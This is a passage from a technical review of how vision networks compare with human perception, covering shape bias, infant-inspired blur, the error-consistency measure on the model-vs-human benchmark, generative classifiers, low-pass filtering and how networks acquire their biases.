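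Blur removes all fine waves, including strong ones, while the contrast filter removes all weak waves, including coarse ones. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse waves carry the overall structure of an object, while weak coarse ones carry little more than texture. Blurring a photo of an elephant, for example, leaves the faint mottling of its skin, whereas the contrast filter can remove the mottling and keep the contrast between the elephant and the sky.

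The comparison between the two filters was not entirely even. Fine waves tend to be weak in photographs, so the contrast filter also removes much of what a blur would. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so its filter stays on for longer. The researchers could adjust the strength of the contrast filter through $\beta$ and $\lambda$ when looking for a high shape bias, while the acuity measurements fixed the width of the blur. A stronger or longer blur might have narrowed the gap.

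The contrast filter is also less closely tied to human data than the blur. Studies of infants show how contrast sensitivity grows relative to an adult's, but not that a newborn misses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. So although the diet's timing comes from human measurements, the strength of the contrast filter, its most important part, comes largely from tuning. Lu and colleagues describe the filter as an approximation, and they got similar results with a gradual cut-off and with sensitivity that varied between coarse and fine patterns.

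### Learning outlines first

Other researchers have given networks outlines directly instead of imitating infant vision. Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, used software to turn photographs into line drawings, then trained networks on the drawings before the originals. On STL-10, a small collection with ten categories, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on colour photographs from 68.8% to 73.6%. The network matched ordinary training with only 70% of the labelled photographs. On ImageNet, a different network improved only from 67.9% to 68.8%. Human-like preparation again seems to help most when data is scarce, although the two experiments also differed in network and task.

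Pretraining on line drawings could have helped simply by giving the network extra training, regardless of what the images looked like. The researchers therefore also pretrained networks on photographs repainted in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso. These helped too, but less than line drawings did, so the outlines probably matter. Reversing the order is less informative. A network trained on photographs and then on drawings classified only 13.4% of photographs correctly, which mostly shows that it had lost what it had learned from the photographs.

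Software, not a person, drew the lines and chose which ones to keep. Its training used CLIP to reward drawings that preserved the meaning of the photograph. Some of the gain could therefore come from CLIP's much larger training set rather than from the simplicity of drawings.

*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used silhouettes to train a network. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels by giving two altered copies of one photograph similar features and different photographs different features. Another program cut out the silhouette of the main object in each photograph. The researchers grouped silhouettes with similar features and called the centre of each group a shape prototype. The network also had to move each photograph's features towards the prototype for its silhouette, so the features of a pencil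 and a flute might end up close together.

The table gives accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, measured with a linear classifier on the learned features. MoCo v2 is a standard contrastive method.

| Training | After 100 passes (%) | After 400 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 61.7 | 77.0 |
| Shape prototypes throughout | 70.2 | 71.8 |
| Shape prototypes for 100 passes, then MoCo v2 | 70.2 | 78.0 |

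Shape prototypes helped the network a lot at first but hindered it if they were kept throughout training. Early in training, the groups of similar silhouettes increasingly matched the real categories. Later they matched them less, as one would expect once the network has to distinguish objects with similar outlines, such as a pencil and a flute. Training with prototypes also produced the only shape bias above 0.5 in the comparison, and better results at dividing up scenes and estimating depth. Like the line drawings, the silhouettes were machine-generated, so the bias resembles a human one, but the researchers did not measure it in people.

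A network may also learn about shape from seeing objects from many sides. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on what a simulated animal would see as it moved around. The networks relied on colour at first and later on shape. By varying the simulated experience, the researchers found that this change came from seeing many views of the same object. An object's outline changes gradually as the viewer moves around it, which encourages the network to learn how the views are related. Infants see blurred images and changing views during the same months, so a network that becomes more human-like with one of them does not show which produces the bias in children.

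## Do machines come to make human mistakes on degraded images?

Training on blurred or noisy pictures can bring a network's preferences closer to people's, but a network that fails as often as people may still fail on different pictures. Researchers therefore show people and machines the same degraded images and check whether both get the same ones wrong.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate observers agree on most images just by both being right. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann therefore proposed a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It is the statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

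$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the share one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. For observers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$p_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

A kappa of 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that.

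Suppose a person and a machine are each right on 72% of images. By chance, both would be right on 51.8% and both wrong on 7.8%, so they would agree on 59.7%. If they actually agree on 74.6%, kappa is $(0.746 - 0.597)/(1 - 0.597)$, or about 0.37. In a thousand images, each makes 280 mistakes, and both are wrong on about 153 of the same images, compared with 78 by chance.

The name is slightly misleading because the measure also counts images that both observers get right. *Beyond accuracy* defends the name by arguing that accurate observers agree on most images, so their few errors reveal the most about how they differ.

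*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read kappa, proved for observers of equal accuracy. Suppose the machine copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of images, and is right or wrong independently on the rest. Kappa equals the fraction copied, so a machine that copied 37% of the person's results would score 0.37.

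### Why unequal accuracy limits the score

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, it can't share all of the person's mistakes. Two observers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ can agree on at most $1 - |a_1 - a_2|$ of the images, which limits kappa. The table gives the limit for a person who is right 72% of the time.

| Machine's accuracy (%) | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 |
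| 72 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.44 |
| 95 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0 |

A low score can mean that the machine fails on different images than people do, or only that it is much better or worse than they are. For example, a machine that is always right scores exactly 0 when compared with anyone who makes a mistake.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the fraction copied, even if the machine's accuracy differs from the person's. The limit remains, though, because a machine that is nearly always right has few mistakes to share. They suggest aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

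### The model-vs-human benchmark

The standard test comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in 17 experiments. In a darkened room, they saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, then chose one of 16 categories such as chair, dog or airplane. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass.

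Twelve of the experiments alter photographs in a controlled way, for example by blurring or rotating them, lowering the contrast, or adding noise. The other five use sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures in the style of paintings, and cue-conflict images. Several people saw the same images, so individual mistakes can be compared. The benchmark calculates kappa between a network and each person, then averages over people, over strengths of each alteration, and finally over the 17 experiments.

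The researchers tested 52 networks. On 12 of the 17 experiments, including those on contrast, added noise and rotation, the best networks were more accurate than people. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blur. ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer from 2023, later averaged 80% accuracy across all 17 experiments, compared with 72% for people.

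These comparisons may understate human ability because people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The benchmark's photographs also come from ImageNet's training set, so networks trained on ImageNet had probably already seen the undegraded originals.

The mistakes of more accurate networks were not always more human-like. In the five experiments where people were more accurate than the networks, a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. In the other 12, more accurate networks were no more consistent with people. The limit on kappa may explain part of this difference. As a network that is less accurate than people improves, its accuracy gets closer to theirs, which raises the limit, while a network that is already more accurate moves further away.

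Training on far more images often made the networks' mistakes more like people's. Of the 52 networks, CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, had the highest error consistency with people. But its consistency with people was still well below that between one person and another.

### How noisy is the ranking?

Geirhos and colleagues reported these scores without uncertainty estimates. Klein and colleagues added them by bootstrapping, in which they drew images at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the likely range.

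In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the range was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. This is roughly the difference the benchmark had found between people and machines, and each benchmark condition has only 160 to 640 images. Averaging over many conditions makes the overall scores more reliable, but every network's range still overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them, so the main finding held. The order of the networks was much less certain. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that reuses the same human data, a version of CLIP was again first, but any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues suggest collecting at least a thousand answers from each observer.

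### The claim for generative classifiers

Most recognisers are discriminative, so they learn to estimate the probability of each category given an image. A generative model instead learns how probable an image is given a category, and can also produce new images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that a discriminative network can succeed with a few convenient features, such as the grass around a cow, while a generative one has to account for the whole picture, including the cow. This is a reason to expect a generative model's mistakes to be more human.

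In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers and ran them on the benchmark. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture with these models, the researchers added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They then chose the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original.

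This procedure follows from Bayes' rule. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category $y$ for an image $x$ is the one with the highest $p(x \mid y)$. A diffusion model can't calculate that probability exactly, but a small reconstruction error indicates that it is high. The third generator, Parti, calculates the probability directly.

Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31, the highest anyone had reported, compared with 0.28 for CLIP and 0.26 for ViT-22B. Its shape bias was 0.99, slightly above the human average of 0.96. Jaini and colleagues concluded that generative classifiers approximate human recognition surprisingly well.

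All three generators supported the claim about shape bias, with scores of at least 0.92. The claim about human-like mistakes depended mostly on Imagen. Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23, no better than the best discriminative networks, and Imagen's lead of 0.03 over CLIP is small for such a noisy measure. The researchers acknowledged that the generators also differed from the other networks in size, training data and image resolution. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) adds that most of this evidence comes from diffusion models, so other generative classifiers may not behave the same way.

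Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training teaches a model to ignore fine detail. To test this, they added similar noise to the images for an ordinary ResNet-50, both in training and in testing. The network's shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 43%. Its error consistency, which measures how much it fails on the same images as people, also fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

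### A smaller picture has the same effect

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) offered a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the test images to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, while the standard networks received them at 224 by 224. Shrinking an image is a form of low-pass filtering, because each new pixel combines several original ones and stripes narrower than the new pixels blend into an even grey.

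The researchers tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a publicly available, non-generative relative of CLIP. They left the network unchanged, shrank the test images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In a second version, they applied a Gaussian blur with a width of 2.5 pixels. The people whose answers they used had seen the unfiltered images.

| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
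| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP with blur | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The blurred network surpassed Imagen and halved the gap between Imagen's score and the human score. Stronger blur kept increasing shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Nearly all the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tried also improved on both measures. With a blur of 3 pixels, a standard ResNet-101 had a shape bias of 0.80, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise.

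Blur also reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, but this can't explain the gain in error consistency. If the network had made extra mistakes at random until it was right 72% of the time, its error consistency would have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.24, judging by the average figures. The mistakes that blur added must have been concentrated on images people also found difficult.

The experiment shows that a discriminative network can reach Imagen's level of human-like errors without generative training, but it doesn't rule out an effect of generative training. Stable Diffusion and Parti took images at 512 and 256 pixels and still had a human-like shape bias, so shrinking the input can't explain their bias. Both models compress images internally before processing them, though, which may remove some detail. Running Imagen on larger images would be a more direct test, but the version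 in the experiment works only at 64 by 64 pixels.

### What people can see in a fifth of a second

Wolff and colleagues think blur works because it resembles a limit of human sight. The contrast sensitivity function describes this limit in terms of how much contrast people need to see stripes of each width. Fine stripes need more contrast, partly because the eye's optics blur them and the retina has a limited density of light receptors.

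The function also depends on viewing time. When people can look for as long as they like, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When the stripes are flashed briefly, sensitivity shifts towards wide stripes, so the visual system behaves more like a low-pass filter.

The researchers used measurements from 1979 to estimate the curve for 200 milliseconds, the benchmark's viewing time. The Gaussian blur that best matched it was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that had given the highest error consistency. When they filtered the images with the human curve itself, error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur.

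This is the paper's best evidence for a link to human vision, because the curve came from experiments with stripes and did not use the benchmark's images or answers. It suggests that some of the earlier gap between people and machines arose because the networks received fine detail that people could not see in the time available, and had little to do with how they recognise objects.

The match is only approximate. The 1979 experiments used moving or flickering stripes, so the researchers had to adapt the results to pictures that appear and disappear suddenly. They also gave coarse patterns much more weight when comparing the curves, because these patterns carry most of the contrast in natural images. People's sensitivity and mistakes both change with longer viewing, and the researchers did not test whether the same blur would help in that case.

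The timing of the blur seems to matter. In earlier work by Jang and Tong, networks trained on a mix of clear and blurry images had slightly higher error consistency than standard ones, but still below 0.2. Training on blurred images makes a network better at recognising them, which may remove some of the mistakes that limited eyesight causes in people. The developmental visual diet also filters images only during training, so its strong effect on shape bias doesn't imply an equally strong effect on shared mistakes.

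### A filter fitted to the answers

Wolff and colleagues also tried to find the best possible filter. They used a learning algorithm to strengthen or weaken each combination of horizontal and vertical detail, while keeping OpenCLIP's weights fixed. For each image, they used people's answers to work out whether a machine as consistent as possible with people should be right or wrong. If it should be wrong, they trained the filter to steer the network towards the incorrect category to which it already gave the highest probability.

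The resulting filter kept mostly coarse detail, which supports the idea that low-pass filtering is close to optimal. Its error consistency was 0.38, slightly higher than the blur's. But the filter had 12,544 adjustable numbers, while the benchmark has fewer than 12,000 images, and the researchers used all the images both to fit the filter and to test it. They limited overfitting by favouring smooth filters with few large values. Even so, 0.38 is probably higher than the filter would achieve on new images.

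The researchers also chose the width of the blur using benchmark scores. This is a smaller concern, because the blur has only one adjustable number and the human contrast curve gave nearly the same result.

### Accuracy against consistency

Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency that any machine could achieve. For a given number of correct answers, a machine scores highest if it is right on the images that most people got right. The researchers tried every possible number of correct answers in each condition and averaged the best results. The maximum was 0.674, which required an accuracy of 0.67.

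The imaginary machine's score of 0.674 is higher than the 0.43 between people because a machine that gives the majority answer can agree with each person better than people agree with one another. The networks trained on similarity judgements had the same advantage when they predicted people's majority choices. But the imaginary machine has every participant's answers, including those affected by a blink or a misclick, so a recogniser given only the images is unlikely to reach that score.

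Above an accuracy of 0.67, the highest possible error consistency falls, and it reaches 0 for a machine that is always right, because that machine has no errors to share with people. ViT-22B illustrates the conflict between accuracy and error consistency. It was more accurate than people but had an error consistency of only 0.26, although its accuracy would have allowed a much higher score.

Wolff and colleagues suggest that the conflict goes beyond arithmetic, because a machine that outperforms people must use features that people do not. That seems likely for fine detail, but a machine could also outperform people by using the same features more reliably. It would then avoid their random errors but still misidentify the pictures that people regularly misidentify.

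### Between generative and discriminative training

The dispute over Imagen is hard to settle by comparing existing models because they differ in many ways at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* therefore varies the training objective while keeping the architecture and data the same. It uses joint energy-based models, in which one network learns both to classify images and to generate them.

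The network gives image $x$ a score $f_y(x)$ for each category $y$. As in an ordinary classifier, the scores determine the probability of each category:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The same scores determine how probable the image itself is, since $p(x)$ is proportional to $\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. If the only categories are cat and dog, with scores of 2 and 0, the probability of "cat" is 88%. Adding 3 to both scores leaves this unchanged but makes the image about 20 times as probable. The network can therefore learn which images are realistic without changing how it classifies them.

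The researchers trained 11 versions, in equal steps from purely discriminative to purely generative training. Error consistency was highest near the middle of this range. Shape bias increased with the share of generative training and came close to 0.7 in the best mixed versions. Every version had the same input, so resolution can't explain these effects. The training objective seems to matter, even if low-pass filtering accounts for much of Imagen's result.

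A purely generative network never learns to categorise, so its low score is less informative than it looks. The more useful finding is that adding some generative training to a discriminative network made its mistakes more like those of humans. But even the best mixture of the two had lower error consistency than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which learned from much larger collections of images and text.

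The best mixture also depended on the measure. A network with 30% generative training best matched the ClickMe maps, which show the parts of an object that people find useful for recognising it, while one with 80% came closest to the split of human votes in CIFAR-10H. None of the networks had trained on human judgements.

### Harder images change the ranking

An average over the whole benchmark combines pictures that people find easy with others that nobody can recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted the conditions by how much harder they were for people than undistorted images. They converted each accuracy $a$ to $l = \ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and calculated

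$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{distorted} - \bar{l}_{clear}}{s_{clear}}$$

where $s_{clear}$ is the standard deviation for clear images. If people average $l = 3$ on clear images (about 95% right) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $l = 1$ on blurred ones (73% right), then $\Delta$ is $-4$. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on the same scale, although their physical settings have nothing in common.

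The conditions fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out when they ranked the networks, because people were guessing and hardly agreed with one another. Convolutional networks matched people's mistakes better than vision transformers did on moderately degraded images, but worse on severely degraded ones, where the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero for blur and noise. Networks trained on both images and text did well in both of these groups.

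So a network's place in the ranking partly depends on how hard the test images are. The results can't show whether architecture causes the difference, because the families also differed in their training. None of the networks agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, but the comparison used ordinary networks, without the blur that had helped OpenCLIP.

### Sharing a mistake without sharing the answer

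Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person labels a blurred cat a dog and a machine labels it a truck, the measure counts this as full agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

The two measures sometimes gave different results. At very low contrast, people failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. With strong blur, they gave the same wrong answer more often, presumably because the remaining shape suggested a particular object. Of the three kinds of degradation that the researchers compared most closely (blur, low contrast and the removal of coarse detail), blur also produced the largest gap between people and networks on this measure.

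People and machines can also differ in how much more often they mistake one category for another than the reverse. In the comparison by Caglar and colleagues, people had small imbalances of this kind across many pairs of categories, while standard networks had larger ones in fewer pairs.

The networks that did best on error consistency, including CLIP, did not share the human pattern. When the researchers combined all strengths of each degradation, these networks had lopsided confusions in about 50% of category pairs, compared with 92% for people. The networks' most common wrong answer also changed more between kinds of degradation than people's did. A network can therefore fail on many of the same images as people while confusing different categories.

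Training on distorted images produced a third pattern. The networks' lopsided confusions became slightly smaller than people's and still affected fewer pairs. An overall score combining the size of the confusions with the number of pairs affected fell within the human range, so it overstated how closely these networks resembled people.

Random slips may account for some of the breadth of human confusions. The researchers counted a pair as lopsided if the two directions differed at all, so an occasional wrong click could be enough. An ordinary network makes no such slips because it gives the same answer to the same image every time. The small size of the differences is easier to trust because it held for each person separately, so averaging across people did not produce it. Adding random slips to the networks' answers would show how much of the difference in breadth between people and networks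 remains.

### Has training on human judgements helped?

No study appears to have shown that training a network on human judgements raises its error consistency with humans on new degraded images. Wolff and colleagues describe direct training for this purpose as "underexplored", and Caglar and colleagues leave networks trained on human similarity judgements to future work.

Success on other tests doesn't show that a network makes human mistakes on degraded images. AligNet improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, but accuracy can rise while a network's mistakes become less human. Training on split votes makes a network unsure about the same images as people, but the published comparisons used small photographs and digits and did not measure error consistency on the benchmark.

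Wolff and colleagues' learned filter comes closest, since it learned from people's answers. But it changed the network's input, not the network itself, and its score came from the same images it was fitted to. To show that human judgements help, researchers would need to train on one set of images and test on another, with answers from different people. They would also need to compare the result with a simple blur, which raises error consistency to 0.37 without retraining.

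## Where do a learned model's biases come from?

Blurring the test images gave OpenCLIP a human-like shape bias without changing its weights, so a human-like score doesn't show that training produced the bias. Finding the source of a bias takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

### The same score from a different learner or a different image

Consider again a classifier that tells cats from elephants by shape and texture. Shape has strength 1, so it is $+1$ for a cat's outline and $-1$ for an elephant's. Texture has strength 2, perhaps because it covers more of the picture, so it is $+2$ for fur and $-2$ for wrinkled skin. Both cues predict the label in every training photograph. The classifier has to give each ordinary cat a total of 1:

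$$w_s + 2w_t = 1$$

The smallest weights that do this are $w = (0.2, 0.4)$. Shape supplies 0.2 of the total and texture 0.8. For a cat in elephant skin the total is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the answer is "elephant".

If we retrain the classifier on photographs whose texture has a strength of only 0.5, the smallest weights become $(0.8, 0.4)$, and shape supplies 80% of the total. If the cat in elephant skin has equally weak texture, its total is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the classifier labels it "cat".

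We can instead keep the original weights and reduce the texture to 0.25 in the test image. The total is then $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so the answer is again "cat". Both classifiers now give the answer that matches the shape in their test images, but only the retrained one has different weights. The table gives the total for a cat in elephant skin, where a positive number means "cat".

| | Test texture 2 | Test texture 0.5 | Test texture 0.25 |
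|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with texture 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Trained with texture 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

On the same images, the two classifiers differ by 0.6 in every column, because retraining raised the weight on shape from 0.2 to 0.8 and did not change the weight on texture.

Real networks show the same ambiguity. Doshi and colleagues found that removing the background texture from the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks, without retraining, about as much as training on stylised images did. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted the cue-conflict test to resemble the tests psychologists give children, and a wide range of pretrained networks then preferred shape. One of their changes, described in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023),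 was to fade the background texture. The networks chose shape more often as the texture became fainter.

### When networks prefer the stronger cue

The example assumes that the two cues never disagree during training. If each were sometimes wrong, the best linear classifier would rely on each cue according to its reliability, and it could compensate for a weak cue with a larger weight. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that linear models were almost unbiased under these conditions, but nonlinear networks were not.

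Their experiments separate a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one test, the core cue was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue only 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong. Nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones.

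The researchers then made pictures containing a circle and a square. Each shape's colour was an imperfect clue to the label. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more reliable. Similarly, bird-recognition networks did better on birds in misleading surroundings when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. An animal's fur covers more of a photograph than its outline does, so texture may have the same advantage in ordinary training.

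### Cropping, colour and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the correct answer. One set contained large letters made of copies of a small letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to do so. The preference for texture must therefore come more from training on ImageNet than from limits on what the networks can learn.

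One cause was random cropping, a routine step in that training. Each time a network processes a photograph, software usually first cuts out a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of the area, and enlarges it. A small crop of an elephant shows plenty of skin but little outline. Always using the centre of the photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.20 to 0.28, and shape bias also rose in three other networks. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, since random crops also give a network more variety to learn from.

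They then altered the appearance of the training images. Each row of the table adds a change to the ones above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named shape (%) | Named texture (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 0.26 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 0.31 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 0.36 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
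| No crops below 64% of the area | 0.49 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Alterations applied more often | 0.55 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 0.62 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The network gave the shape label more than three times as often at the end as at the start, so its score did not rise merely because it became worse at texture. It also improved on sketches, from 22.4% to 30.5%. All the versions were tested on the same images, which rules out the ambiguity in the two-cue example. The absolute scores have the usual problems of cue-conflict images, but the differences between rows are informative.

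Much of the information about shape was already present before these changes. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, a linear classifier trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, although AlexNet's own answers favoured texture. Like the cue with a weight of 0.2 in the example, shape was available to AlexNet but contributed little to its answers.

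Even training images without objects can encourage sensitivity to shape. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across an animal's retina. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulations of these waves grouped test images by shape in their later layers, whereas untrained networks grouped them by colour. More waves made the effect more robust. The test measured how the networks' features are organised, so it doesn't establish how they would classify a cue-conflict image.

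### Objectives and architectures

A network's training objective affects its preference for texture less than it first appears to. A ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive method SimCLR had a shape bias of 0.37, compared with 0.22 after ordinary training on labels. But SimCLR trains a network to match copies of the same image that have been altered in colour and blur. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained on labels with the same alterations, the shape bias was 0.40, so the alterations can account for the whole gain.

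Another objective, working out how far a picture had been rotated, gave 0.32. The researchers suggest that textures that look alike at every angle don't help with this task. A third objective, which also matched altered copies but used different alterations, gave only 0.14. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the images differed as well as the objectives. The experiments that mixed generative and discriminative training kept the images the same, so they are better evidence that the objective itself has some effect.

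Architectures modelled on the brain did not reliably produce human preferences either. Three versions of CORnet, a network designed to match the primate visual system, had shape biases of 0.15, 0.37 and 0.20. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the main operation in transformers, changed its shape bias only from 0.23 to 0.20. By contrast, changing a ResNet-50's training recipe but not its architecture greatly reduced the network's dependence on intact local shape.

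Architecture matters much more for position. The network that sorted the stars and moons by location was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which lacks a convolutional network's shared filters. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, trained both kinds of network on ordinary handwritten digits. On new digits of the same kind, the MLP was right 98.5% of the time and the convolutional network 99.2%. When the digits were shifted to a different place, the MLP's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the convolutional network's was 98.1%.

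### Passing on a bias through a teacher's answers

Abnar and colleagues then tested whether the MLP could acquire the convolutional network's bias through distillation. They trained the MLP only on ordinary digits and the convolutional network's probabilities for them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP trained on labels | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
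| MLP taught by another MLP | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| MLP taught by a convolutional network | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Convolutional network trained on labels | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |

The control in the second row shows that learning from a teacher's probabilities in itself improved accuracy on shifted digits by about 2 points, while learning from a convolutional teacher improved it by nearly 14. The student's features also came to resemble the teacher's. Some of an architecture's bias is evidently present in its outputs for ordinary images, for example in which untidy 7s it gives a small probability of being a 1. But the student remained 47 points behind its teacher on shifted digits, so training on those outputs did not replace having the architecture.

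The researchers found a similar effect with language. LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time, were better than transformers at making verbs agree with distant subjects, and transformers improved when they learned from an LSTM.

A teacher can also pass on a bias that came from its training images. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel, which makes them especially responsive to edges. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a teacher trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor. The student had the same ResNet-34 architecture but was trained on the ordinary photographs, using both their labels and the teacher's probabilities.

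The event-camera teacher's student had a shape bias of 0.375, compared with 0.212 for a network trained only on labels. Using a teacher trained on edges that software had traced in the photographs raised the bias only to 0.270, so edges don't explain the whole gain. Since the event-camera teacher and its student had the same architecture, the teacher's stronger shape bias presumably came from its images. The student still relied more on texture than on shape, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

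Kihara and colleagues did not use human judgements, but AligNet also uses distillation, training other networks from a teacher fitted to people's odd-one-out choices. Distillation can transfer a bias that came from an architecture, a camera or a person, and the student's behaviour alone is not enough to identify the source.

### What a network learns first

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) claims that a network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, first uses differences between the categories' average images in the training data, then relations between pairs of pixels, and only later more complex relations.

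For images, one can describe this order in terms of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that simple networks learn to use amplitude first and phase later. An edge appears where the peaks of many waves line up, so an object's outline depends heavily on phase. Amplitude is closer to a measure of a surface's overall coarseness. Learning amplitude first could therefore give texture an early advantage, although real textures also depend on phase.

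Features that are simple for a network to learn are not always coarse. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) describes four artificial datasets, each with useful information concentrated at a different level of detail. Networks learned either coarse or fine detail early, depending on which better distinguished the categories. But in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks relied on a few coarse components even though the many fine ones predicted the answer better. They learned to use the fine components when no coarse ones competed with them.

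*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) offers another explanation: networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and simple patterns may be frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. In that case, the learner's apparent bias would partly be a property of the data. Datasets in which complicated patterns are common and simple ones are rare would help separate the effects of the learner from those of the data.

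A cue that a network learns early can also prevent it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers brightened every training photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat. The network learned to use only brightness and did not learn to recognise the animals in unaltered photographs. The paper calls this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains mathematically how a network can fit its labels with some useful features and never learn the others.

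In the two-cue example, suppose both weights start at zero and each training step changes them in proportion to the remaining error and to the strength of their cue. The texture weight then grows twice as fast as the shape weight. When the total reaches 1, no error remains and learning stops at $(0.2, 0.4)$. If shape were the only cue, its weight would have reached 1.

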